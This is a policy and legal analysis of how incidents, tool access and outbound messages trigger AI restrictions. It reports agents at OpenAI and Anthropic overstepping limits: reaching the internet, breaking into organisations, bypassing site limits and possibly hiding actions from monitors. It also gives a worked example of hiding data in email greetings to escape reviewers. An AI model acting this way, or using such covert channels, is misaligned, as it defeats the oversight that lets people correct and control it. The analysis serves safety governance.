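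Detection took about 15 minutes of the roughly 2 hours 50 minutes between the contact and the shutdown, and the response took the rest. If this was a highest-priority alert, staff exceeded the 30-minute limit in the August monitoring rule by about two hours.

The reviewer needed clear authority to stop the run and a rule for what to do if the automatic stop failed. A more sensitive detector would not have solved either problem. OpenAI revised its response procedures afterwards. A drill with a harmless test alert might have revealed both weaknesses earlier, though it can't fully reproduce the pressure of stopping an expensive training run.

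Mediafax reports that OpenAI later found similar cases that the monitoring system had also rated as less severe than expected. Some alerts treated an attempt at outside contact as a failure because the agent had not received the information it requested, even though its requests had left the isolated environment. A rule that counts contact only after a reply could miss an agent that sends out a confidential file.

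### How the September pause ended

OpenAI's conditions for ending the pause were confirming that the gap was closed and carrying out more red-teaming. Training and internal inference resumed on 1 October, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the announcement to 23 October.

The first condition requires OpenAI to achieve a result, but it covers only one gap. OpenAI added blocking controls at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the contact. Read literally, the second condition only requires OpenAI to run the tests, so OpenAI could meet it even if the tests went badly.

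Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI kept some connections after the Hugging Face breach for services such as logging and authentication. Agents testing these services found weaknesses in almost every one, which gave them limited internet access. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before training resumed. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out a more difficult one.

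Outside confirmation was limited. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. These flaws were separate from the September gap, so they don't show that OpenAI restarted too early, but they illustrate why an outside test is stronger evidence of a repair than a company's own statement.

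OpenAI ended the pause after 11 days but replaced it with a looser restriction. It now trains its frontier models without internet access and intends to continue until it considers its safeguards adequate, which could take years. It bases that judgement on the state of alignment research, its monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure. It has not published a measure for any of these, and it doesn't control the last one.

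OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved in the incident, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. Mediafax reports that OpenAI planned a new training run with additional alignment measures and tests.

### Restrictions at Anthropic

In August, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. These environments are the settings and tasks in which a model practises during training. A month before the post, the company had disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The pause on training environments was narrower than OpenAI's in September because it covered only the higher-risk ones, but it required someone to decide first which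 environments were risky.

On 9 October, Anthropic imposed a wider restriction after finding that Claude models had bypassed limits and taken unauthorised actions on real websites, including some belonging to government agencies. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations. It also discontinued some public evaluations or moved them offline. Anthropic will restore access once it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

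Anthropic described the cases as having minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that they occurred in both tests and internal use, while the cut in access applied to internal evaluations. Anthropic said it would continue to review internal agent use and training environments. There may be good reasons to treat the two settings differently, since employees need web access for their work and an evaluation can often use stored pages. But an agent that submits a real form against instructions causes the same problem in either setting.

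Anthropic tested its new detection and blocking tools on the reported cases, and the tools stopped all of them. Like OpenAI's replay, this test shows that the tools can handle mistakes the company already knows about. To show that the tools are reliable, Anthropic would also need to test them on cases that nobody used in designing them, and to state what failure rate it would accept.

### Banks that had no incident of their own

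An event at one organisation can also trigger restrictions at another. Several large and mid-sized US banks tightened controls on their own agents after the OpenAI incidents, although none of the banks had been affected, according to a November 2026 Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times. Several set up teams to study how the models had bypassed restrictions and whether the banks' own systems had similar weaknesses.

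The report relies on unnamed sources, and some details come from only one of them. According to these sources, the banks limited which systems agents could access, which credentials they received and how long they could work. The banks also kept passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach, so that an agent could not alter evidence of its actions. Some of these controls already existed, and the banks tested or extended them.

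The banks mostly narrowed what agents could do and kept them running. Stopping an agent can interrupt loan processing or fraud detection, so the banks were reviewing kill switches and testing backup processes for the work that would stop. A bank with a working backup can shut an agent down on weak evidence instead of waiting for certainty, because the work can continue without the agent.

The report mentions no condition for lifting the new limits. If they are permanent security improvements, they may not need one. But a bank might have limited running time as a precaution before it knew how its agents behaved over longer periods, and that kind of limit should have a review date.

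### Broad and narrow pauses

A broad pause is faster to impose because nobody has to separate safe work from unsafe work first. In a hypothetical case, a developer has 200 workloads, and an engineer needs two hours to check whether one can reach the internet. Ten engineers would need 40 hours to check them all. If the developer waits for the results, every faulty workload can keep running until an engineer checks it. Stopping everything first delays research and requires the same checks, but it prevents further contact while the engineers do them.

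This favours OpenAI's approach in July, which was to halt work broadly and then decide on each workload separately. The September statement instead set shared conditions for all the paused work. Shared conditions are simpler, but they make a low-risk evaluation wait for repairs that may have nothing to do with it.

The losses from a broad pause are harder to estimate. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards after July had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but published no total. A pause can also delay safety research, which often requires running the same models with the same tools. A News reports that on 30 November OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards across the industry. The argument is reasonable, although OpenAI has an interest in rules that bind its rivals. If only one developer stops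 after an incident, it falls behind the others, and its managers may hesitate to stop again.

A narrow pause avoids much of this disruption if the cause is well understood. If one agent misused one connection and the developer can confirm that no other system has it, closing that connection may be enough. OpenAI could not have been confident in September that this would be enough, because its later tests found weaknesses in nearly all the remaining connections.

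The July halt is the clearer model. It was broad, but it named two properties an engineer could check: the ability to execute code and the use of tools that could access the internet. With the phrase "Tool-use (defined broadly)", staff know to stop when in doubt, which is useful during an emergency. But it is harder for outsiders to check whether the company kept its word, because the company can decide later what the definition included. A developer could use the broad phrase on the first day and, within a week, publish a list of the covered models, activities and exceptions, along with the test results needed to resume each kind of work.

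## How the law treats tool access and automated messages

When a trigger is part of a statute, regulators and courts decide what its words cover, sometimes after years of litigation. The main AI statutes make little use of tool access when assigning extra duties. The EU's AI Act assigns them mostly by a system's purpose, while the laws on advanced AI in California and New York assign them by computing power and revenue. The trigger for outbound communication with the longest record in court comes from a 1991 American telephone law, written when people were worried about machines that dialled numbers at random.

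### Intended purpose under the AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties, such as risk management, logging and human oversight, apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs an outside assessment under EU law. It is also high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and border control. Annex III has no entry for agents. *AI Agents*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, reports the Commission's position that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions cover them.

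According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, last updated October 2026), the duties for Annex III uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were late. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that the delay did not change the duties themselves.

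The Act defines intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", as the provider describes it in instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is roughly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, explain how to apply the definition. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. For Annex III, the Commission calls intended purpose "the only relevant determinant".

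A provider has to classify a system before putting it on the market, so the trigger for stricter controls doesn't depend on use. It doesn't depend on tool access either, since two agents with identical tools can fall into different classes if their providers describe them differently.

### A general-purpose agent that starts ranking applicants

Suppose a software company sells an office agent that can read files, search the web, manage a calendar and send email. An employer later uses it to rank job applicants, a use listed in Annex III.

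The agent may have been high-risk before the employer bought it. Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes them. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show the agent sorting CVs. The draft addresses an uncertainty described by Gardhouse and colleagues about whether a provider's own description could keep an agent out of the high-risk class, or whether authorities could look past it to how people actually used the agent. It would put many general-purpose agents in the class by default. Tools matter here only as evidence of foreseeable use. A ready-made connection to applicant-tracking software would make hiring a more foreseeable use than a connection to a spreadsheet would.

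If the software company did exclude hiring, clearly and in every document, the provider's duties would pass to the employer. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on these duties when it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The employer would have to show that the agent meets the requirements for high-risk systems, and the software company would no longer be the provider of that system. Normally the first provider must hand over technical documentation, explain known failures and give the new provider access for testing. It does not have to do any of this if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one, so the exclusion that kept the agent out of the high-risk class also leaves the employer to prove compliance without the software company's help.

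What counts as changing the purpose is less clear. The Act separately recognises "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside the intended purpose. A recruiter who pastes twenty CVs into the agent one afternoon might only be misusing it. An employer that connects the agent to its applicant database and gives it standing instructions has more plainly given it a new purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify the distinction.

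AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* gives a similar example, in which a team connects a document summariser to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. AAIF advises teams to review the classification whenever they change an agent's purpose, data access, tools or affected users. This advice is broader than the legal trigger but easier to follow, because a team will notice a new connection sooner than a change of purpose.

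Giving an AI system a new tool often doesn't change how the law treats it if its purpose stays the same. In the draft's recruitment examples, some systems that contact outsiders are exempt, while one that need not contact anyone is high-risk.

| System in the draft | Contact with the outside | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks CVs for a recruiter | None needed | High-risk |
| Looks for candidates on social media and job boards | Searches outside sites | High-risk |
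| Checks applicants' backgrounds | Collects official records and online information | High-risk |
| Schedules interviews | Sends reminders to candidates | Exempt |
| Acknowledges applications | Emails candidates | Exempt |
| Confirms professional accreditations | Looks up official registries | Exempt |

The three exempt systems perform a "narrow procedural task" under the Act. This is one of four exemptions, all for systems that do not materially influence a decision, and none applies to a system that profiles people. The European Commission describes the interview scheduler as purely logistical. A candidate could still lose the job if the scheduler sent her to the wrong building, but the classification is meant for systems that help to judge applicants.

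A tool changes the system's class if it changes what the system contributes to the decision. If the scheduler gained web search and began reporting on applicants' online history, it would resemble the background checker in the third row. Web search is read-only, and a coding agent such as Claude Code would normally run it without asking for approval. The scheduler stays exempt if it sends email, even though approval rules usually treat that as more serious than web search.

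Splitting the work between agents does not help the provider much. If one agent ranks applicants and another invites the top ten to interview, the draft treats them as one system, because together they influence who gets the job. The draft is inconsistent about how far this goes. One paragraph covers agentic systems only if their linked actions serve an intended high-risk purpose. A later paragraph denies the exemption to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", and doesn't repeat the condition. Read literally, the later paragraph would take away the scheduler's exemption because it worked alongside other agents, even if none of them assessed anybody. The narrower reading better fits the stated aim of stopping providers from designing systems to avoid the rules.

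Human approval does not lower a system's risk class either. The European Commission reasons that a person's involvement cannot change what a system is for, and that the Act requires human oversight of systems already classed as high-risk. A provider therefore can't make a CV-ranking agent low-risk by adding an approval button. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the task itself is procedural or preparatory.

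### When a new tool is a substantial modification

Adding a tool to a high-risk system can trigger a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the legal requirements. The Act requires one after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A deployer that makes such a change to a high-risk system becomes the provider, as it does when it changes the purpose.

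Suppose the provider of a CV-ranking agent assessed it with read-only access to applications, then adds a function that sends rejection letters. The agent is high-risk with or without that function, but the original oversight may have relied on a recruiter seeing each ranking before the applicant heard anything. If the new function removes that step, the provider has a strong reason to treat the change as a substantial modification. If the first assessment already covered automatic letters, switching them on later does not require a new assessment.

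The trigger therefore depends heavily on a document the provider wrote earlier. A provider that listed every tool it might ever add would have to show that the system complied when it had all of them, which should discourage the longest lists.

A similar trigger applies to most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply. The rules cover these systems only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore keep using an old ranking agent unchanged for years without meeting the new requirements, but rebuilding it around a new set of tools could bring it under them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

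*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still writing its guidance on substantial modification. The lack of guidance is a problem for agents, whose behaviour can change without anyone adding a tool, for instance as they store more notes from past work. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour has drifted. Regulators have not yet adopted or rejected this demanding reading. It fits the definition of substantial modification, since a provider that cannot tell how an agent has changed can hardly show that it planned for the change.

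An agent's actions can also bring it under other EU laws without changing its risk class under the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues map common agents to the laws that can apply to them. A coding agent can come under the Cyber Resilience Act if its code goes into products with digital elements, and a customer service agent can come under the Digital Services Act if it works on an online platform. They list the ePrivacy Directive for a sales agent that writes to prospects, since the directive generally requires consent before marketing to individuals through automated calling systems or email. The inventory of external actions they recommend is therefore useful even to a company that is sure its agent is not high-risk.

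### Where tools count: models with systemic risk

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and these mention tool access. The strictest apply to models with systemic risk, meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model below that level, "having regard to the criteria set out in Annex XIII".

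Those criteria include the size of the training data and the number of users. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, which summarises them, also mentions a model's "level of autonomy and scalability, or the tools it has access to". The Commission makes an overall assessment, so no single tool is enough for a model to qualify, and a model with no tools still can.

The wording is odd, because a model has only the tools that somebody connects to it. If the criterion refers to the tools a provider supplies, a provider could lower its chance of facing stricter controls by selling the model without tools and letting customers attach a browser or a payment account. If it refers to the tools a model can operate competently, it is closer to a measure of capability. The annex lists tools in the same item as benchmarks and evaluations, which favours the second reading.

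The Act also sets out how a designation can end, which many of the company rules in earlier sections do not. A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designated model once six months have passed since the decision, but it must give new, detailed and objective reasons. Withdrawing a tool might be such a reason under the first reading, but it would prove little under the second, because the model could still use the tool if someone reconnected it.

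The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers of general-purpose AI models can meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. The Act lets providers rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but only harmonised standards give them a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament gives the same account in its timeline, whereas Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the code gives a provider that presumption. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

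The code's safety chapter treats a model's affordances, including its access to tools, as a possible source of systemic risk. Providers must test a model with tools and scaffolding if it will be used with them. Gardhouse and colleagues note that every signatory must assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

Tools also affect when a provider must reassess a model. During the model's life, the provider runs lighter evaluations at "trigger points" that it sets in advance. The code suggests basing these on factors such as elapsed time, training compute, user access or affordances. The provider must also update its report on the model if there are reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds. One of the code's examples is a material change in affordances, such as access to additional tools.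 A provider that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model.

This is the European rule closest to a trigger based on access. A provider that gave a released model its first tool for moving money would have to decide whether the change was material. If it was, the provider would have to complete the assessment before customers could use the tool. The assessment might not lead to any new restriction. If the risk proved unacceptable, the provider would have to limit or stop deployment until it had added safeguards and repeated the process.

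The provider can dispute what counts as "material," and the code binds only providers that sign it. A customer that connects the same model to its own payment system has no duties under the code. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that model providers can't fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines their model with particular tools in a particular setting. The customer knows about the combination, but the provider has the duty to reassess and may learn of the combination only through later monitoring.

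### Computing power and revenue in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and give the state government summaries of their assessments of the risk from using models internally.

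Neither number depends on tool access, so a developer is in the same position whether its model is in a sealed laboratory or has live internet access. A developer must also publish a report before it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. A lawyer could argue that connecting a model to the internet for the first time is a substantial modification, but the statute does not list which changes qualify.

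The law covers a model's actions through its definitions of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Those kinds include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading the control of its developer or user. These descriptions of use are relevant when a developer assesses what might go wrong.

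Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that can count even if nobody is injured, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's server might therefore fall outside both provisions if it injured nobody and didn't try to hide what it was doing. A trigger such as "any unauthorised access to an outside system" would cover the break-in without any need to establish deception.

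Tool access can still have indirect legal consequences, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a company's framework promises extra safeguards once a model has certain tools, the state can enforce that promise. This is why the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was partly a legal one. The requirement also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less or to describe its triggers vaguely.

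New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it too now uses computing power and revenue as triggers, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 had a trigger more relevant to agents. It counted a model autonomously doing something no user had requested as a safety incident, but only if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

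Legislators chose computing power rather than tool access to decide whom their laws cover, possibly because computing power is easy to state as a number and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. Tool access can change at any time. As a result, a smaller model with broad access to other people's systems falls outside both laws, however much damage it does.

### What "capacity" meant in American telephone law

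Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act in 1991 after complaints about automated marketing calls. The Act prohibits using an "automatic telephone dialing system" or an artificial or prerecorded voice to call a mobile phone, unless the recipient has consented or the call is for an emergency. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the law, and most courts have treated text messages as calls. A recipient can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful. Ten thousand unlawful texts can cost a company at least $5 million, which is why so many people have litigated the definitions.

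The law defines an automatic dialling system, or autodialer, as equipment with "the capacity" to store or produce telephone numbers using a random or sequential number generator, and to dial them. This is an access trigger. On one reading, a company that typed in every number by hand would still be using an autodialer if its equipment had that capacity.

The hard question was how much someone could modify a device and still say it had the capacity all along. In 2015 the FCC decided that capacity included a device's potential abilities, such as those it would gain from new software, as long as the potential was more than theoretical. Its example of a device that would not qualify was the rotary phone, which gave little guidance on newer devices.

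In *ACA International v. FCC* (2018), a federal appeals court in Washington threw out this interpretation. The FCC's reading made nearly every smartphone an autodialer, because installing an app can enable the phone to dial automatically. The court imagined someone who texts a party invitation to ten acquaintances without their prior consent. Under the FCC's reading, she would have broken federal law ten times and would owe at least $5,000. The judges did not believe that Congress had meant to cover the most common communication device in the country.

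The court also noted a possible solution that nobody had asked it to adopt. The law forbids making a call "using" an autodialer, which could mean using the automatic dialling function. A phone's unused potential would then hardly matter, because the law would apply only when someone had loaded the software and placed calls with it. Under that reading, the trigger would depend mostly on use rather than access.

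Appeals courts then disagreed about a different part of the definition, and the Supreme Court settled the question in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid had received texts warning him of attempts to log in to a Facebook account, though he said he had never had one. Facebook's system sent the texts automatically to stored numbers, and Duguid argued that any equipment able to store and dial numbers was an autodialer. The Court held that an autodialer must have the capacity to store or produce numbers using a random or sequential number generator, and that Facebook's system did not qualify. It was also concerned that a broader definition would cover ordinary phones. The Court did not decide how much modification the word "capacity" allows.

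As a result, a shop's AI agent that texts existing customers from a stored list is probably not an autodialer, even if it chooses the recipients, writes each message and decides when to send it. The definition depends on generating random or sequential numbers, which marketers have largely stopped doing. But if "capacity" included potential abilities, an agent that can run code and send texts could count as one, because it could write a random number generator in one line of code. The 2018 argument about smartphones applies to such an agent almost unchanged.

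The law's other condition, the use of an artificial voice, has adapted better. In February 2024, weeks after calls imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to skip a primary, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the 1991 law. A company that uses one to call a mobile phone needs the recipient's prior consent, whatever its equipment can do. Because this condition depends on use, Congress did not have to amend it to cover a technology that did not exist in 1991. The recipient of a call can also hear at least some of the evidence that a voice is artificial, while a customer who gets a text cannot tell how a computer picked her number.

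The FCC's ruling has since lost some of its authority. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), a case about faxes, the Supreme Court held that district courts hearing these lawsuits don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the statute. A judge could now decide independently whether a synthetic voice is "artificial", though a ruling that it isn't would be surprising given the word's ordinary meaning. The law's coverage of text messages is less certain. District courts have since divided over whether a text is a "telephone call" under the law's separate do-not-call rules.

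Companies also redesigned their systems so that a person was involved in placing calls. In 2020, a federal appeals court held that Hilton's calling system was not an autodialer, partly because employees had to press a button before it placed each call. They did not have to consider whether the recipient wanted to hear from Hilton. Anyone who writes "without human approval" into a trigger for AI agents should expect companies to add a similar button to avoid the stricter controls.

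In 2021, Florida began requiring consent for sales calls that involved an automated system for the "selection or dialing" of numbers. In 2023, legislators changed "or" to "and", so the requirement arguably no longer covers a salesperson who picks the numbers and lets software dial them. An AI agent that both chooses whom to call and places the call meets the definition in either version.

The telephone cases are a reason to define "can" in an access trigger for AI agents. A rule about systems that "can send messages" should state whether it covers only the connections and permissions enabled today, also those an administrator could switch on, or anything the agent could build for itself. The first version is the easiest to check, but it misses an agent that finds its own route out, as OpenAI's did. A developer worried about very capable models may therefore still want the broader version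 for them, despite the disputes it would cause. A use trigger avoids most of these disputes, but nobody can sue under it until someone has made an unlawful call.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act covers outbound communication, whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people to inform them that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*, a law firm's summary, reports that the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 and that a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For example, an AI telephone hotline must identify itself as an AI at the start of a call and remind the caller from time to time during a long one.

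This trigger only requires a company to add a notice, so it can cover many systems without much harm. The interview scheduler that fell outside the high-risk class would probably need this notice if it discussed possible times with candidates, but a traditional out-of-office reply would not.

Human involvement affects whether this duty applies, though not whether a system is classed as high-risk. According to Mondaq, the duty does not cover a tool that only assists a human representative who delivers the final response. The email assistant from earlier sections needs no notice while it drafts replies for an employee to send, but its messages should carry one once it answers customers by itself.

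It is less clear how the rule applies to the employee who releases two hundred letters with one click. She delivers them in the sense that nothing leaves until she presses the button, but a customer who writes back with a question is in practice corresponding with the assistant. The rule is meant to let people know whom or what they are dealing with, which favours a notice unless she has read the letters. But the duty falls on the provider that designed the assistant, which cannot know how carefully she reads. A provider that offers both drafting and automatic sending could avoid the uncertainty by adding the notice by default and letting employees remove it from the letters they have read.

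## Arguments for and against triggers based on tool use

Stricter controls cost more than a disclosure notice, because they slow people down and take functions away from them. Tying such controls to tools and messages therefore needs a better defence. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Tool calls and outbound communications are the main routes by which AI systems do serious harm.
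2. People can observe tool calls and messages more easily than a model's intentions or abilities.
3. Restricting them lowers expected harm at an acceptable cost.
4. Therefore, organisations and regulators should tie stricter controls to them.

Even if the premises are true, the conclusion also depends on whether some other trigger would do the job better.

### Harm through text alone

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 mostly support the claim that AI systems cause harm through tools. The agents that deleted a company's production database and broke into Hugging Face could not have done so without them. But lists of incidents overrepresent harm done through tools because it is easier to notice. The owner of a deleted database notices and complains, while someone a chatbot has talked into a bad decision may not report it because she still believes the idea was her own.

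*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how much conversation alone can change people's views. The experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. The median persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

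The AI beat every group of human persuaders, including ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters lost even though they chose the issues and the researchers paid them to prepare. The best performers among the debaters, canvassers and tournament winners could also earn up to £1,000 extra.

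| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused, compared with the control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The last row covers 43 of the debaters, who returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

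The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants largely could not tell them apart.

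In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The participants had also chosen to take part in paid online studies, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is easy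 to agree to. A fraudster who wants someone's savings would meet more resistance, but might need only one conversation to succeed, and the victim would not get the money back by changing their mind months later.

The word "main" in the first premise is therefore too strong as a general claim, but much of the case for outbound triggers still holds despite the experiments. An AI has to reach people to persuade them, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people reached may matter more than how persuasive each message is. A campaign that has an AI text 100,000 voters must give it a way to send messages, which a trigger on outbound communication would catch. If defined narrowly, the same trigger would miss a popular chatbot that people open themselves. A cap on message length and speed would address that case more directly, but it would also inconvenience users who want long answers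 quickly.

The idea of making an AI safe by only letting it talk is much older than these experiments. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed an "Oracle AI", a system more intelligent than any human that acts in the world only by answering questions. They found that even this narrow design is quite difficult to control. One obvious reason is that the AI could persuade whoever reads its answers to act on them.

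*Dreams of Friendliness*, an essay on the same kind of system, raises a different objection. An AI that only answers questions leaves the questioner to manage the consequences, which a well-designed AI that acts in the world would manage itself. The questioner may be carrying out a plan that no human could have invented, so she can't be expected to foresee where it leads. The AI may not warn her unless it considers what its answers will cause and cares about the same things she does.

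*Tools want to become agents* argues that an AI without tools may later be given them. Suppose a user asks such an AI for the best realistic plan to reach a goal with the resources she controls. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the work than anyone she could hire, so the best plan may be to connect the AI to the world and let it act. Despite the paper's title, the argument doesn't require the AI to want anything, because the recommendation would be a correct answer to her question.

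This is a reason to distrust a ban on tools as a permanent solution. It is a weaker objection to a trigger based on access, because that trigger fires when she follows the advice and makes the connection. The weak point is the person deciding whether to make an exception, who has just read a persuasive case for it.

### Seeing a call without seeing its purpose

Software can record a tool call's time, function and recipient exactly, but not the agent's reason for making it. Ability is also harder to record than a tool call, because measuring it takes tests whose results people dispute, as they did over GPT-5.3-Codex.

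Triggers based on tool use can miss harm that arises from the combined actions of several agents, as can happen when agents set prices. Legal commentary on Mondaq discusses a paper on agents that the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a body of four UK regulators, published on 31 March 2026. The commentary describes research in which AI agents in simulated markets settled on prices above the competitive level without anyone telling them to. Suppose two shops each give an agent a single tool, which changes prices on the shop's own website. Each shop's log would show only ordinary, permitted price changes. The harm would be visible only by comparing the two logs, and neither owner can read the other's.

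The same commentary mentions agents that hid messages within ordinary text, also in simulated conditions. This takes very little text. For example, a hypothetical agent allowed to email only one approved supplier could open some emails with "Hello" and others with "Hi". Each choice carries one bit, so thirty emails can carry any nine-digit account number, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. Somebody at the supplier would have to know the code, but a reviewer who read all thirty emails could find nothing wrong.

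One way to look for a purpose is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes tests of whether some agents are harder to monitor than others and whether a more capable monitor can learn more from the same material. OpenAI explains that reasoning models learn in training to treat this text as a private space where nothing they write will be punished. That may make the reasoning more candid, but the evidence then depends on how the developer trained the model, which an outside inspector usually can't examine.

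OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further and models to become more aware of when someone is testing them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

The second premise still holds because it makes only a comparison. A log of calls is incomplete evidence of what an agent is doing, but it's easier to obtain than evidence of what the agent intends, and that difference would grow if Pachocki's forecast is right. The premise doesn't show that permitted calls are harmless, though people often treat them that way. A company that approves the supplier's address usefully limits where information can go directly, but it learns very little about what the emails are for.

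### What restrictions cost

The third premise compares two quantities, and writing them down helps. Let p be the chance that a system causes a certain harm in a year, H the size of that harm, e the share of the expected harm that a restriction would prevent, and C the yearly cost of the restriction. The restriction is worthwhile if:

e × p × H > C

Suppose a supplier's agent saves £40,000 a year, and banning it would prevent 80% of the expected harm from a leak that would cost the customer £2 million. If the yearly chance of that leak is 1%, the ban prevents £16,000 of expected harm, which is less than the savings lost. If the agent handles the customer's confidential records and the chance is 5%, the ban prevents £80,000 and is worth it. These numbers are invented, and the chance of a leak is usually the hardest to estimate in practice, but the example shows why a single answer for all agents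 is likely to be wrong.

Many companies nevertheless use one. Lawyers writing on Mondaq report that large corporate buyers now often forbid their suppliers to use any agentic AI, in a clause that has become "almost boilerplate". The lawyers object that the ban also covers an agent that runs entirely within the supplier's own systems, where it might handle scheduling, invoices or stock and never touch the buyer's data. For that agent, p is close to zero for leaks of the buyer's data.

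The objection to blanket bans comes from these lawyers, since the regulators' paper did not discuss such contracts. To show what a supplier might lose under a ban, they cite a study mentioned in the paper, in which a generative AI assistant helped customer support staff resolve about 15% more issues per hour. But a ban on agents might not affect assistants, so the study is weak evidence of how much a supplier would lose. The lawyers also don't report how many contracts contain the clause.

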